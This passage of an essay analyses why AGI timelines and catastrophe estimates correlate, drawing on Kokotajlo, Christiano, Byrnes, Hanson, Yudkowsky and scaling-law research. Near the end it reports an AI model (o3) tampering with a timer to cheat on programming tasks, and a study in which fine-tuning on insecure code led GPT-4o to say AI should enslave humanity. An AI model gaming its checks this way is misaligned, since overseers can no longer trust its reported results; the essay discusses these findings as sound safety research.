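| An experiment supports W itself | 67% | 31% |

The same ten-point change in her timeline adds 1, 2.8 or 6 points to her catastrophe estimate, depending on what caused the change. In the chips case it adds 1 point, because only the direct effect applies. The forecaster's opinion adds 2.8 points because it is weak evidence for W, which is one reason someone might expect AGI early. The experiment adds 6 points because it changes her timeline only by changing her mind about W. Her estimate then rises by 0.6 points for each point of timeline, the same as the slope between the camps, because she has moved part of the way from one camp to the other.

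The correlation between people's timelines and their catastrophe estimates is the right guide for someone whose timelines shortened because they are coming to share the belief that separates the groups. If someone's timelines shortened only because of news about chips, following the correlation would move their catastrophe estimate much too far. Knowing that someone's timelines got shorter is therefore not enough to work out their new estimate.

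Nadia could also count the same evidence twice. If the experiment has already raised her credence in W to 67%, she shouldn't treat her shorter timeline as new evidence for W and raise her estimate again. This mistake is easy to make with real AI news, because one result can bear on chips, algorithms and the nature of intelligence at once.

### Beliefs that shorten timelines and lower risk

The order reverses if a belief makes early arrival more likely but catastrophe less likely. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a possible example. It suggests that the current way of building AI might be unusually safe. Today's systems first learn from human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values, so it may be fairly easy to train them to act on those values. Instilling human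 goals would be much harder in a system that had learned from scratch by playing strategy games such as StarCraft. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be built with current methods.

Let V be the claim that these methods are enough to reach AGI and are also comparatively safe. With invented numbers again, suppose V affects timelines exactly as W did, with an 80% chance of early arrival if it is true and 20% if it is false. Early arrival still adds ten points of risk, but V now takes ten points away:

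| | AGI within ten years | AGI later this century |
|---|---|---|
| V is true | 25% | 15% |
| V is false | 35% | 25% |

The camp that believes V has the shorter timeline but the lower catastrophe estimate, 23% compared with 27% for the camp that rejects V. The slope between them is about −0.07. An undecided person would go from 25% to 27% on learning that AGI will come early, and to 23% on learning that it will come late, a gap of four points. If their credence in V were held fixed, the figures would be 30% and 20%, the same ten-point gap as before. Someone who looked only at the camps would wrongly conclude that early arrival is slightly reassuring.

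If many people hold beliefs like V, timelines could have a large direct effect on catastrophe estimates even where the two are only weakly correlated, as they are among attendees of the 2026 summit. Factors that raise catastrophe estimates and factors that lower them could also cancel out across a group. The scaling hypothesis may have both effects.

### Kokotajlo's case for a large direct effect

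Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks timelines and catastrophe estimates should be closely linked, set out his reasons in a 2022 exchange with Paul Christiano. Christiano had published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who considers catastrophe very likely. Christiano asked Kokotajlo whether shorter timelines should change any of the disagreements. At the time, Christiano gave about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040, where a singularity meant something like an economy that doubles every year or two.

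Kokotajlo answered that most of the disagreements would survive. But he thought that if Christiano gave a singularity by 2030 a 50% chance, he would also come to expect:

- a faster takeoff;
- less competent governments and societies;
- a takeoff more concentrated in one place or one project;
- less success from policy and international coordination;
- less progress in alignment, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network);
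- fewer really useful warning shots, meaning accidents that alarm people without ending in catastrophe.

He added that Christiano's p(doom) would of course be significantly higher.

Some of these changes result from having less time, so they would happen even if AGI came early only because of a glut of chips. Less alignment progress, less prepared governments and less effective policy are therefore mainly part of the direct effect.

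Early arrival of AGI is mainly evidence that takeoff will be fast, rather than a cause of faster takeoff. Kokotajlo links the two because he thinks both are likely if AGI is fairly easy to build. Commenting on Heninger's essay later that year, he recalled Christiano saying something similar, that takeoff would obviously be very fast if AGI arrived by 2030. These are judgements about what an early arrival would indicate, so speeding up AGI with more chips wouldn't necessarily make takeoff faster by the same amount.

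Whether one project dominates takeoff depends mostly on how fast takeoff is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff is more likely to produce many powerful actors, because commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. A fast takeoff would leave less time for either.

Warning shots are harder to classify. They require a period in which AI can do visible damage but can't yet take over. If extra chips bring every stage forward by ten years, that period might be as long as before, although governments would be less prepared to respond. If AGI arrives early because the last steps are easy, the period may be short. So Kokotajlo's prediction of fewer useful warning shots is based partly on lost time and partly on an inference about how easy those last steps are.

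Kokotajlo also described what he took to be Christiano's median future. In 2035 people are still in control, with huge bureaucracies of cheap, very capable AI systems working for them. These systems lack a few key skills, such as pursuing goals over long periods, so they don't threaten humanity's survival. They have transformed the economy and caused some minor disasters. Policymakers take the risks seriously, and there are probably treaties. Alignment research has had thirteen more years, and ten times as many outstanding researchers have at least five years' experience. The singularity is still more than five years away. Kokotajlo thought this world had a better than even chance of turning out well, but he didn't expect it to happen.

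The picture is appealing and a good argument that time is valuable, but a long timeline accounts for only part of it. Almost any world where AGI took that long would have thirteen more years of research, unless something stopped the research too. The bureaucracies of nearly general AI also depend on AGI being hard in a convenient way, with the dangerous skills arriving last. If a war had destroyed the chip factories in 2023, people in 2035 might have had the extra research but no experience of living with capable AI.

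Whether Kokotajlo is right about Christiano therefore depends on what would move Christiano from 15% to 50%. If someone persuaded him that the missing skills were easy to build, he would have reason to accept the whole list. If he learned only that far more chips were on the way, he would have reason to accept the harms of lost time but not the faster takeoff. With Nadia's invented slopes, the 35-point increase would add 21 points to his catastrophe estimate in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

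### How large the direct effect might be

In 2022 Kokotajlo put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 90% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 75% if it arrived in the 2030s and 50% if it arrived later. Eli Lifland, another AI forecaster, answered the same questions and thought the date mattered less. He gave 60% for 2025 to 2030 and 45% for an arrival after 2060. Katja Grace's estimate fell from 12% to 4% over the same range. Her drop is the smallest of the three in percentage points but the largest as a proportion, so whether her estimate depends heavily on timing is partly determined by which measure we use.

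The forecasters were imagining what they would believe on learning the date, so these numbers can't be read as direct effects of the date. Kokotajlo was surprised by how high his catastrophe estimates for late arrival were. He had often said that if Christiano's longer timelines were right, things would probably be fine. But he noticed that AGI could arrive in 2042 without Christiano having been right. Some of his probability went to "weird" worlds, such as one where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a fifteen-year ban on AI that holds until North Korea builds it. In worlds like that, AI would be cheaper to build by the time it arrived and takeoff would be faster, so the late date would bring little of the safety he associated with longer timelines.

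Lifland's reasons suggest why the direct effect could be moderate. He saw three main ways to avoid catastrophe. If alignment turns out to be easy, extra time matters little. If it takes hard technical work, extra time probably helps, although some of it might pass before there are AI systems worth studying. If success also depends on strong coordination between governments and companies, he leaned slightly towards thinking a delay would help, but was unsure because less safety-minded developers might have taken the lead by then.

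Forethought's analysis compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower on the longer timelines. One reason is that people would have more time to prepare. The effective altruism movement, which supports much of the work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the movement would be between two and six times as large. Society would also have eight more years of progress in fields such as cybersecurity and philosophy. Another reason is that takeoff might be slower, which would let people use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. But Forethought expects slower takeoff on longer timelines partly because both would result if AI progress were difficult. An estimate of the direct effect of longer timelines would exclude the reduction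 in risk that comes from this shared cause.

Growth in safety work might also matter less than it seems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would draw a large amount of extra high-quality work to the problem, and that the quantity would probably outweigh the advantages of doing the work in sequence. If most of the useful effort arrives when AGI is visibly close, losing ten earlier years does less harm than a simple count of years would suggest. A fast takeoff would leave little time for that late effort, so the earlier years would matter more. The size of the direct effect may therefore depend on the same beliefs about takeoff that we are trying to hold fixed.

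Some people think AGI arriving early could make takeoff safer. Developers would have had less time to accumulate chips, so there would be less spare computing power for a new system to exploit, and coordination might be easier. Others reply that developers could still greatly expand their use of computing power over a few years, so a very early AGI might have more room for sudden growth. This disagreement makes even the direction of early arrival's direct effect on risk less certain than Kokotajlo suggests.

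Longer timelines also carry risks. Forethought notes that AI short of superintelligence might raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic, and that more capable AI might later lower it. If so, a longer wait would mean more years of exposure to the higher risk. Someone whose catastrophe estimate includes AI-assisted pandemics should probably expect a change in timelines to have a smaller direct effect on that estimate than someone who counts only AI takeover.

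## The belief that general intelligence is simple

Many real people hold some version of Ines's belief that general intelligence rests on a few simple ideas. The belief supports her high estimate of conditional risk much better than it supports her short timeline.

This belief holds that a few ideas, or one compact learning algorithm, are enough to produce general intelligence. The algorithm may have to learn an enormous amount before it can do anything useful, but its designers don't have to supply what it learns. The opposing view is that general intelligence is mostly a large collection of separate skills and knowledge, and that no single discovery can replace the work of building it up.

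A short algorithm can still be impractical to run or very hard to find. A chess program that checks every possible continuation takes only a few lines to write and would play perfectly, but no computer could finish running it. Some mathematical proofs fit on one page but took decades to discover.

### Evidence from the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in a pair of 2025 essays about "foom" (a sudden takeoff) and "doom" that the genome is too small to specify what an adult knows. It must instead specify something far more compact that grows a brain and lets it learn. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and listing them at even one byte each would take more than 100,000 times as much space. Byrnes added that our 25,000 or so genes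 also have to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body.

This limit is quite loose, since a 750-megabyte program could contain more than ten million lines, enough for thousands of specialised tricks. The argument rules out a brain whose knowledge is written into its genes, but the brain's learning machinery could still be complicated.

Other evidence comes from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that evolution built many specialised modules, which learning mostly just adjusts, with the view that a single general learning algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities. Byrnes holds the second view, which goes back to Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has much the same simple structure throughout. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, which together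 run one learning algorithm that starts from a random state. He admits that nobody knows how the algorithm works. Dozens of theories disagree about what each layer does, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. He takes this to mean that a very powerful idea has yet to be discovered.

A uniform structure isn't necessarily simple, since each repeating unit could be complex. Current AI may also already do roughly what the cortex does. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deeper in the brain), thought that the cortex builds a huge predictive model of the world, much like a language model does. On this view, the important things AI still lacks are what the deeper structures do, and AGI may turn out to be a language model with some extra parts.

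### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias and again on stage in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's position that at some point one AI system would probably take only weeks or hours to become far more capable than anything else around.

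Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to architecture, the general design of a mind rather than its knowledge of particular subjects. He asks how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into architecture are. In the scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, one team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. This AI then finds further insights faster than all the other teams put together, and rebuilds itself each time. Eventually it learns so well that it can go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world in a few weeks. The ordinary advantages of computers over brains wouldn't put this team ahead, because every team has them.

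Yudkowsky gave six reasons to expect such insights. Two concerned chimpanzees, and Hanson answered the other four as follows:

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry or mating patterns could explain this without any difference in design |
| People make many specific errors of reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will improve accuracy without a new design |
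| The invention of science allowed progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and their brains didn't change |
| Researchers aiming at AGI concentrate on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

These replies show that Yudkowsky's evidence has other explanations, but they don't show that intelligence has no simple core. Hanson's case against one rests mainly on the history of innovation, where most of the value comes from many small improvements, and widely useful ideas are rare and need many small ones to support them. He also points to Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He went on to build Cyc, a huge store of knowledge.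 Hanson concedes that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggests that it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

Hanson does expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but he thinks its abilities will come mostly from knowledge and computing power. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the process Hanson had in mind to how gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, over decades or centuries. If Hanson is right, a takeover by one team is unlikely, but it is less clear that AGI will come late. If Lenat was right that knowledge speeds up learning, a machine that can gather knowledge without help could do so at an accelerating rate.

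### How long one missing idea takes

If general intelligence is simple, fewer ideas may be missing, but a timeline also depends on how hard each one is to find. Even if only one is missing, researchers could find it next year or in fifty years. Suppose five ideas are missing, researchers have to find them one after another, and each has a 20% chance per year of being found once they start looking for it. The average wait for all five is 25 years. If only one idea is missing but it has a 2% chance per year of being found, the average wait is 50 years.

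Byrnes makes a similar point with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous math problem with a million-dollar prize. Its proof might be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. He also mentions wheeled suitcases, which could have appeared many years earlier.

Alexander tries to put numbers on the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between two advances, and the last one came *a* years ago, then

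P(waiting more than r years for the next) = a / (a + r)

The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the periods are sixteen years and about five. So even people who think language models can't become AGI have no good reason to dismiss the possibility of AGI in the next few years.

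But the same formula gives a 10% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 81 years. Alexander expects faster progress than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will start to help them. That seems reasonable, but the rule only estimates when the next large advance will come, and AGI might need several. Ines's belief that intelligence is simple supports a short timeline only if she also believes that researchers are close to the missing idea.

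### From a simple core to a dangerous one

If a single idea separates weak AI from general intelligence, capability should jump when someone adds it, provided nothing else limits the AI. For example, a simple algorithm that needed a hundred times more computing power than anyone owned would improve only as fast as people built data centres. Critics of this argument also expect the first version of any new idea to work badly and improve over several years.

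Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. He admits that it might consist of 10,000 small problems, which is close to Hanson's view. He rejects that view mainly because he believes intelligence has a simple core, so his reply will not persuade someone who doubts that.

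One contributor to the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* takes a position in between, expecting software improvements to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before slow and expensive hardware becomes the limit. The gain would probably be about a hundredfold over six to twelve months. This is still alarming, but it leaves people far more time to react than a ten-thousandfold gain in a few days.

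A jump comes with little warning only if the systems just before it look unimpressive. Byrnes thinks they will, and compares them to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Language models acquired impressive abilities early because they imitate human writing, but an AI that had to work everything out from scratch might have few impressive abilities until it was close to overtaking people.

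Simplicity is weaker evidence that one project would end up in control, because a short algorithm is easy to copy. Byrnes himself expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known. A fast takeoff could still leave one project in control, but simplicity would then contribute only by making takeoff fast.

A sudden jump would also deprive people of a long series of weaker systems to learn from. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying earlier versions that failed. Experience with language models would help less if the new AI worked on different principles.

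None of this implies that the AI would be misaligned. If good goals were easy to instil, a sudden jump in capability would be disruptive but might well turn out fine. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a single point of failure is also a single point of success, and that an AI built like a brain might be kind for the same reasons that some people are. Believing that intelligence is simple raises estimates of conditional risk mainly among people who already think alignment takes many attempts, because a sudden jump leaves fewer of them.

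### High risk without a short timeline

Byrnes accepts nearly all of these premises and estimates that superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or roughly 2030 to 2050 counting from 2025. Attendees at the 2026 summit typically expected AGI near the early end of that range. Yet Byrnes finds it baffling that reasonable people put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, as most of the attendees did.

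Byrnes's timeline is longer than it would otherwise be because he thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever their developers add to them. He expects it to come from a different type of AI that learns as the brain does. He guesses that this AI could match a person while running on a single graphics chip from a gaming computer, and that training it would take about a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, people would need between zero and 30 person-years of research to turn it into superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which the same step takes millions of person-years and AI systems supply most of the labour. Byrnes expects a takeoff of two years at most, and possibly less than a week, even if AI does none of the research.

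The simple core affects his timeline a little. It is one reason he won't rule out 2030, since nobody would have to build huge data centres or train thousands of engineers before making a small, cheap system. But one of his readers objected that people have very short timelines only because language models have succeeded. The reader argued that anyone who thinks language models will stall should be relieved, because neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another reader replied that cheap computing now lets researchers experiment at something like the scale of a human lifetime's thinking, but he gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if current progress stalls.

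If Byrnes became convinced that language models will reach superintelligence after all, he would expect it sooner but would probably worry less, because he regards the dangers of language models as the lesser problem. Confidence in language models would therefore affect his views as the claim V did, by shortening timelines and lowering risk. Like Omar, he also believes in a direct effect, since he strongly prefers AGI to arrive later so that alignment research has more time. But he doesn't think that whether AGI is 5 or 25 years away should change anyone's plans very much.

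Yudkowsky now also separates the outcome from the date. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider it an "easy call" that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. But in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's companion website, they write that "nobody knows right now" and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it's too late for governments to act.

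Someone can consistently be confident about an outcome and unsure when it will happen. A geologist can be sure that a fault will produce a large earthquake without knowing in which decade. A later AGI date would therefore not by itself refute Yudkowsky and Soares. Their confidence about the outcome needs a separate argument, and a run of impressive AI results that shortens other people's timelines doesn't justify that confidence.

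### What large trained models suggest about simplicity

Since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, both sides of the old debate have had a much better test case than Eurisko or Cyc. Larger language models have since learned to write software and solve hard mathematical problems. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and had made something like an advance prediction of it. But Yudkowsky didn't think it was enough to show that a network of the same design with 300 trillion parameters, around 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a person.

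People who believe general intelligence is simple can point out that language models learned French, chemistry and programming from text with the same short training algorithm. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's view implied deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need its own engineering. This seems fair as a criticism of Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc.

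In 2011, Robin Hanson cited the success of masses of data over elegant theories and predicted that content and computing power would matter most in AI. A language model runs the same algorithm before and after training, but before training it can't do anything useful. Nearly all of its ability comes from what it absorbs from human writing. Developers have also added many small improvements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred or so little things, although others think most of it came from using more computation.

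Both men were therefore partly right. A short learning algorithm took AI a long way, as Yudkowsky's side would expect. But it did so by accumulating content, and several companies made the progress over several years, so a simple algorithm evidently doesn't have to produce a sudden jump by one team.

Byrnes would say that this evidence is about the wrong algorithm, because language models don't contain the simple core. One of his readers noted that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the designs might all share a limitation of the whole approach. Their similar performance is consistent with both explanations.

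What someone should expect from a simple core depends on whether AI already has it:

| Where the simple core is | Timeline | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Already in today's models | Shorter, since mostly computation, data and engineering remain | Gradual, unless something else speeds it up |
| Missing, but researchers are close to it | Shorter | Sudden |
| Missing, and nobody can tell how far away it is | Very uncertain | Sudden, whenever it comes |

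Ines gets both of her conclusions only in the middle row. The best-known candidate for a missing but close idea is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see its absence as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a solution may be nearer than people assume. If it is, AGI could come early, and safety methods that rely on a model's weights staying fixed might stop working. The same premise would then shorten timelines and raise risk, but only if the new techniques work at large scale and no other major obstacle appears.

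The second condition is especially hard to check. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from 2025, lists memory, continual learning, judgement and insight as possible gaps, but its author admits to not knowing what is missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to doubt that the solution is close. AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which would be pointless if a model could soon learn such things on the job, as a person does. But the companies might want products to sell in the meantime, so their spending is only modest evidence about what they expect.

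## The belief that scaling is enough

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that existing methods will reach general intelligence mainly through more computation, more data and larger models. People who hold it usually have shorter timelines because they think AI already has whatever simple core intelligence needs, so no new idea is required. Its effect on their estimate of conditional risk depends on their other beliefs.

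### From Sutton's lesson to a formula

Rich Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and rewards it for success. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, attempts to encode an understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which defeated the world champion in 1997. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually win.

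His lesson is about which kind of method wins, and he didn't claim that any existing method is enough for AGI. Language models learn mostly from people, but he has since co-founded a company that, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us".

The numbers came a year after Sutton's essay. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln(p). A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. When developers choose the best model size for their budget, the average loss follows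 a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the computation multiplies the loss by about 0.97, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and the amount of text, as long as a shortage of one doesn't limit the gains from the other. The network's shape has only a slight effect on the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varies by a factor of 40.

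The relationship held while computation grew by eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. But it is a pattern in data without an accepted theory behind it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason for the power law is still unclear, so nobody can derive where it will fail.

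A person can accept these scaling laws and still reject the scaling hypothesis, because the laws are about predicting text. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) argued for the hypothesis after OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and a very similar design. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. On the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, they can keep training larger networks on varied data without waiting for new ideas, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. On a weaker version, which Branwen attributed to the AI company DeepMind, AGI needs several brain-like modules that each improve with scale, but researchers still have to invent them.

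### What a lower loss buys

The case for the strong version is that predicting text well eventually requires understanding it. A network first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together. The errors that remain are about harder things, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt, or what a character in a story is plotting. These errors add little to the average loss. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because "she" or "he" likes sweet things. Always picking the right pronoun, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, out of a total of between one and two bits. A tiny improvement in loss can therefore come from a real gain in understanding, but it can also come from memorising more facts.

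A smooth average can hide sudden changes too. A network can store the answers to thousands of sums, but if its training text contains enough different sums, learning to add becomes easier than storing them all. If the network learns thousands of skills this way at different times, its total loss can fall smoothly even though it learns each skill abruptly. Branwen calculated that a thousand times more computation would cut GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. He didn't know what abilities this would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

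Some readers of the same evidence expected little from scaling. An essay on LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that bigger models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning without becoming smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. This looks wrong now that language models solve hard mathematical problems. But developers didn't achieve this by training models only to predict text, so it doesn't fully confirm the strong version of the scaling belief either.

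### The hypothesis in 2026

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes markedly little recent progress in scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 used ten times more computation than its predecessors, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. Companies turned instead to scaling reinforcement learning, which trains a pre-trained model further, for instance by setting it maths problems and rewarding correct answers. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit reinforcement learning with the major capability gains of the preceding months.

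Reinforcement learning seems to scale differently. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's success rate on problems like those in its training follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. This is useful for planning, but the ceiling makes the law less encouraging than Kaplan's. If B is 1, a developer gets 90% of the possible gain at nine times C_mid, and needs 11 times that much computation to reach 99%. Developers can raise the ceiling, but only with better methods or larger models. For example, fixing a small numerical mismatch in the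 software raised it from 52% to 61%.

Gains in one subject may not carry over to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on maths problems with the same reinforcement learning. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training also tended to make a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts, which suggests it had mainly become more reliable at things it could already do. But on BoxNet, a puzzle Qwen had rarely solved, its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. These were fairly small models, and leading companies train on far more varied tasks, so the results give reason to doubt the newer kind of scaling but don't show that it fails.

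Developers can also spend more computation when a model is in use, by letting it reason at length before it answers. According to one analysis of an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning let the model make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, and the extra length improved its performance much more than the training did directly. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of long chains of reasoning recurs every time someone uses the model.

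Dario Amodei thinks all of this fits the original idea. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which wasn't specifically about language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and another early believer in scaling, has moved away from that view. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that an age of research follows. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing.

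The two men may disagree less about the technology than about what counts as an existing method. If every new way of training counts as scaling, almost no result could refute the hypothesis that scaling is enough. The hypothesis would also be much less useful for predicting dates, because some of those training methods have not been invented yet.

### From spending to dates

Someone waiting for an idea can't tell when it will come. Someone who believes in scaling can estimate how much more computation AGI needs, and how fast the computation in the largest training runs is growing. With invented numbers, the wait would be:

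| Extra computation needed | Growing 4-fold a year | Growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 5 years | 17 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 years | 34 years |

The scaling laws don't help with the first column, because nobody knows what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI. Someone who believes in scaling but thinks AGI needs a trillion times more computation could have a very long timeline. But the hypothesis rules out one common reason for a long timeline, the belief that progress will stop until someone has a new insight.

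The growth rate depends largely on money. In 2020, Branwen thought scaling was limited more by companies' will than by hardware. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, which was tiny next to the budgets of governments and large companies. They had plenty of room to spend more, which is a good reason to expect fast progress for a while.

But spending can't grow like this for long. At 2020 prices, a training run a million times larger than GPT-3's would have cost about $5 trillion. In a LessWrong discussion soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, one participant calculated that a one-month run costing $100 billion would need 50 million advanced chips at $2,000 each per month, when Nvidia, the leading maker, was shipping fewer than a million a year. Another participant still gave such a run about a 60% chance within the next few years if scaling kept working. Unless chips get cheaper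 much faster, spending growth will slow once companies reach the limit of what they can afford. Someone who believes in scaling should therefore expect AGI either fairly soon, while spending is still rising quickly, or considerably later.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Sutton considers the contents of minds hopelessly complex and advises researchers to build only the methods that discover those contents. This leaves developers in the position Carlsmith described, without direct control or understanding of a system's goals. Larger networks also contain more learned content that no developer wrote.

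Branwen adds that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who make plans and pursue goals, including villains. Once the model can control a web browser or a robot, it may carry out the plans of a person it is imitating. He doubts that developers could prevent this by removing such people from the training text, because the model might learn to reason about goals anyway. Treating something as if it had a goal is a useful shortcut for predicting many things, even the course of a river.

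The best reply is Forethought's point that the same writing teaches a model what people value. A language model also learns this before it can plan well, so its developers can use that knowledge.

Understanding what people want is different from doing it, though. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one case it tampered with the timer measuring its program's speed. When METR asked the model whether the user had intended such behaviour, its answer was no. It could identify what the user wanted, but its training had evidently rewarded high scores more than honest work.

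Good behaviour can also be easy to undo. In another experiment from 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the examples instead showed users asking for insecure code for a computer security class. A pessimist can point out how little training it took to corrupt the model, while an optimist can answer that the model seems to have a general idea of good and bad conduct, and that if a little training can make it behave badly, training may also be able to keep it behaving well.

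What a model absorbs from human writing is less reassuring as scaling comes to mean more trial and error through reinforcement learning rather than more text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 4% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on one of its 2025 models, but Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. When Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after reinforcement learning, the trained model used fewer different strategies per problem, and 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts. The comparison covered problem-solving strategies rather than moral habits, but if long training can discard some approaches and introduce others, we can't assume that whatever a model absorbed from human writing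 will keep guiding it.

### Who can build it, and how much warning there is

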